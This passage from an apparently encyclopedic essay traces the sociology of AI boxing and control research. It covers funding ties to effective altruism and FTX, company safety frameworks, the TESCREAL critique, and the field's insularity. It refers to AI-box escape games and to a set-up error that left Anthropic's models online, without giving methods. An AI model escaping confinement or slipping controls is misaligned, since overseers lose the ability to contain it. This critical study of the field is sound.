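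*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study to warn of a monoculture, in which a close-knit group relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to document their work and disclose the results of red-team tests, so that outsiders can challenge them. The AI-box games are a good example of the problem, because the transcripts were secret and readers had to rely on the players' reputations.

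Funding is harder to interpret. Many of the field's donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried supported many of the movement's organisations in 2022, until his exchange went bankrupt. At least some of the community's money went to boxing after the idea had lost favour on LessWrong. Babcock and colleagues thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Effective Altruism Ventures for funding their 2016 survey.

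Companies now also influence the choice. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which criticises the field for neglecting anti-Black racism, argues that developers' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that those evaluations shape which research can get funded and published. Developers write these frameworks without consulting the communities that AI affects. On this account, control has an advantage over philosophical work on an AI's goals because it produces failure rates that a company can report. It also fits products that companies already sell. These advantages don't make control mistaken, but they would help it spread even if it were less effective than its supporters believe.

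Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader criticism in their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from values with roots in the eugenics movement.

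Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians' list, so the connection is real. That shared background may help explain why most of the list's discussions of boxes were about how to build a superintelligence safely and few were about whether to build one. But it can't explain why Atkins and Bradbury favoured confinement while Brown and Yudkowsky opposed it. A designer's beliefs also don't determine whether a safeguard works. The fear of losing control is older than the Extropians. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people.

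People inside the field have worried about conformity too. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts what mistakes the community had made, and told them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building a separate intellectual world, these researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. For boxing, one of those strengths would have been regular contact with computer security departments, whose staff knew how real systems fail.

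According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has since responded to its critics by taking in more work on governance and on system safety, which examines how people, organisations and machines fail together. *Mind the Gap!* found in a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers that the field's researchers still work largely apart from those in AI ethics. System safety is especially relevant to boxes because engineers in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades studying failures like the set-up mistake that left Anthropic's models online.
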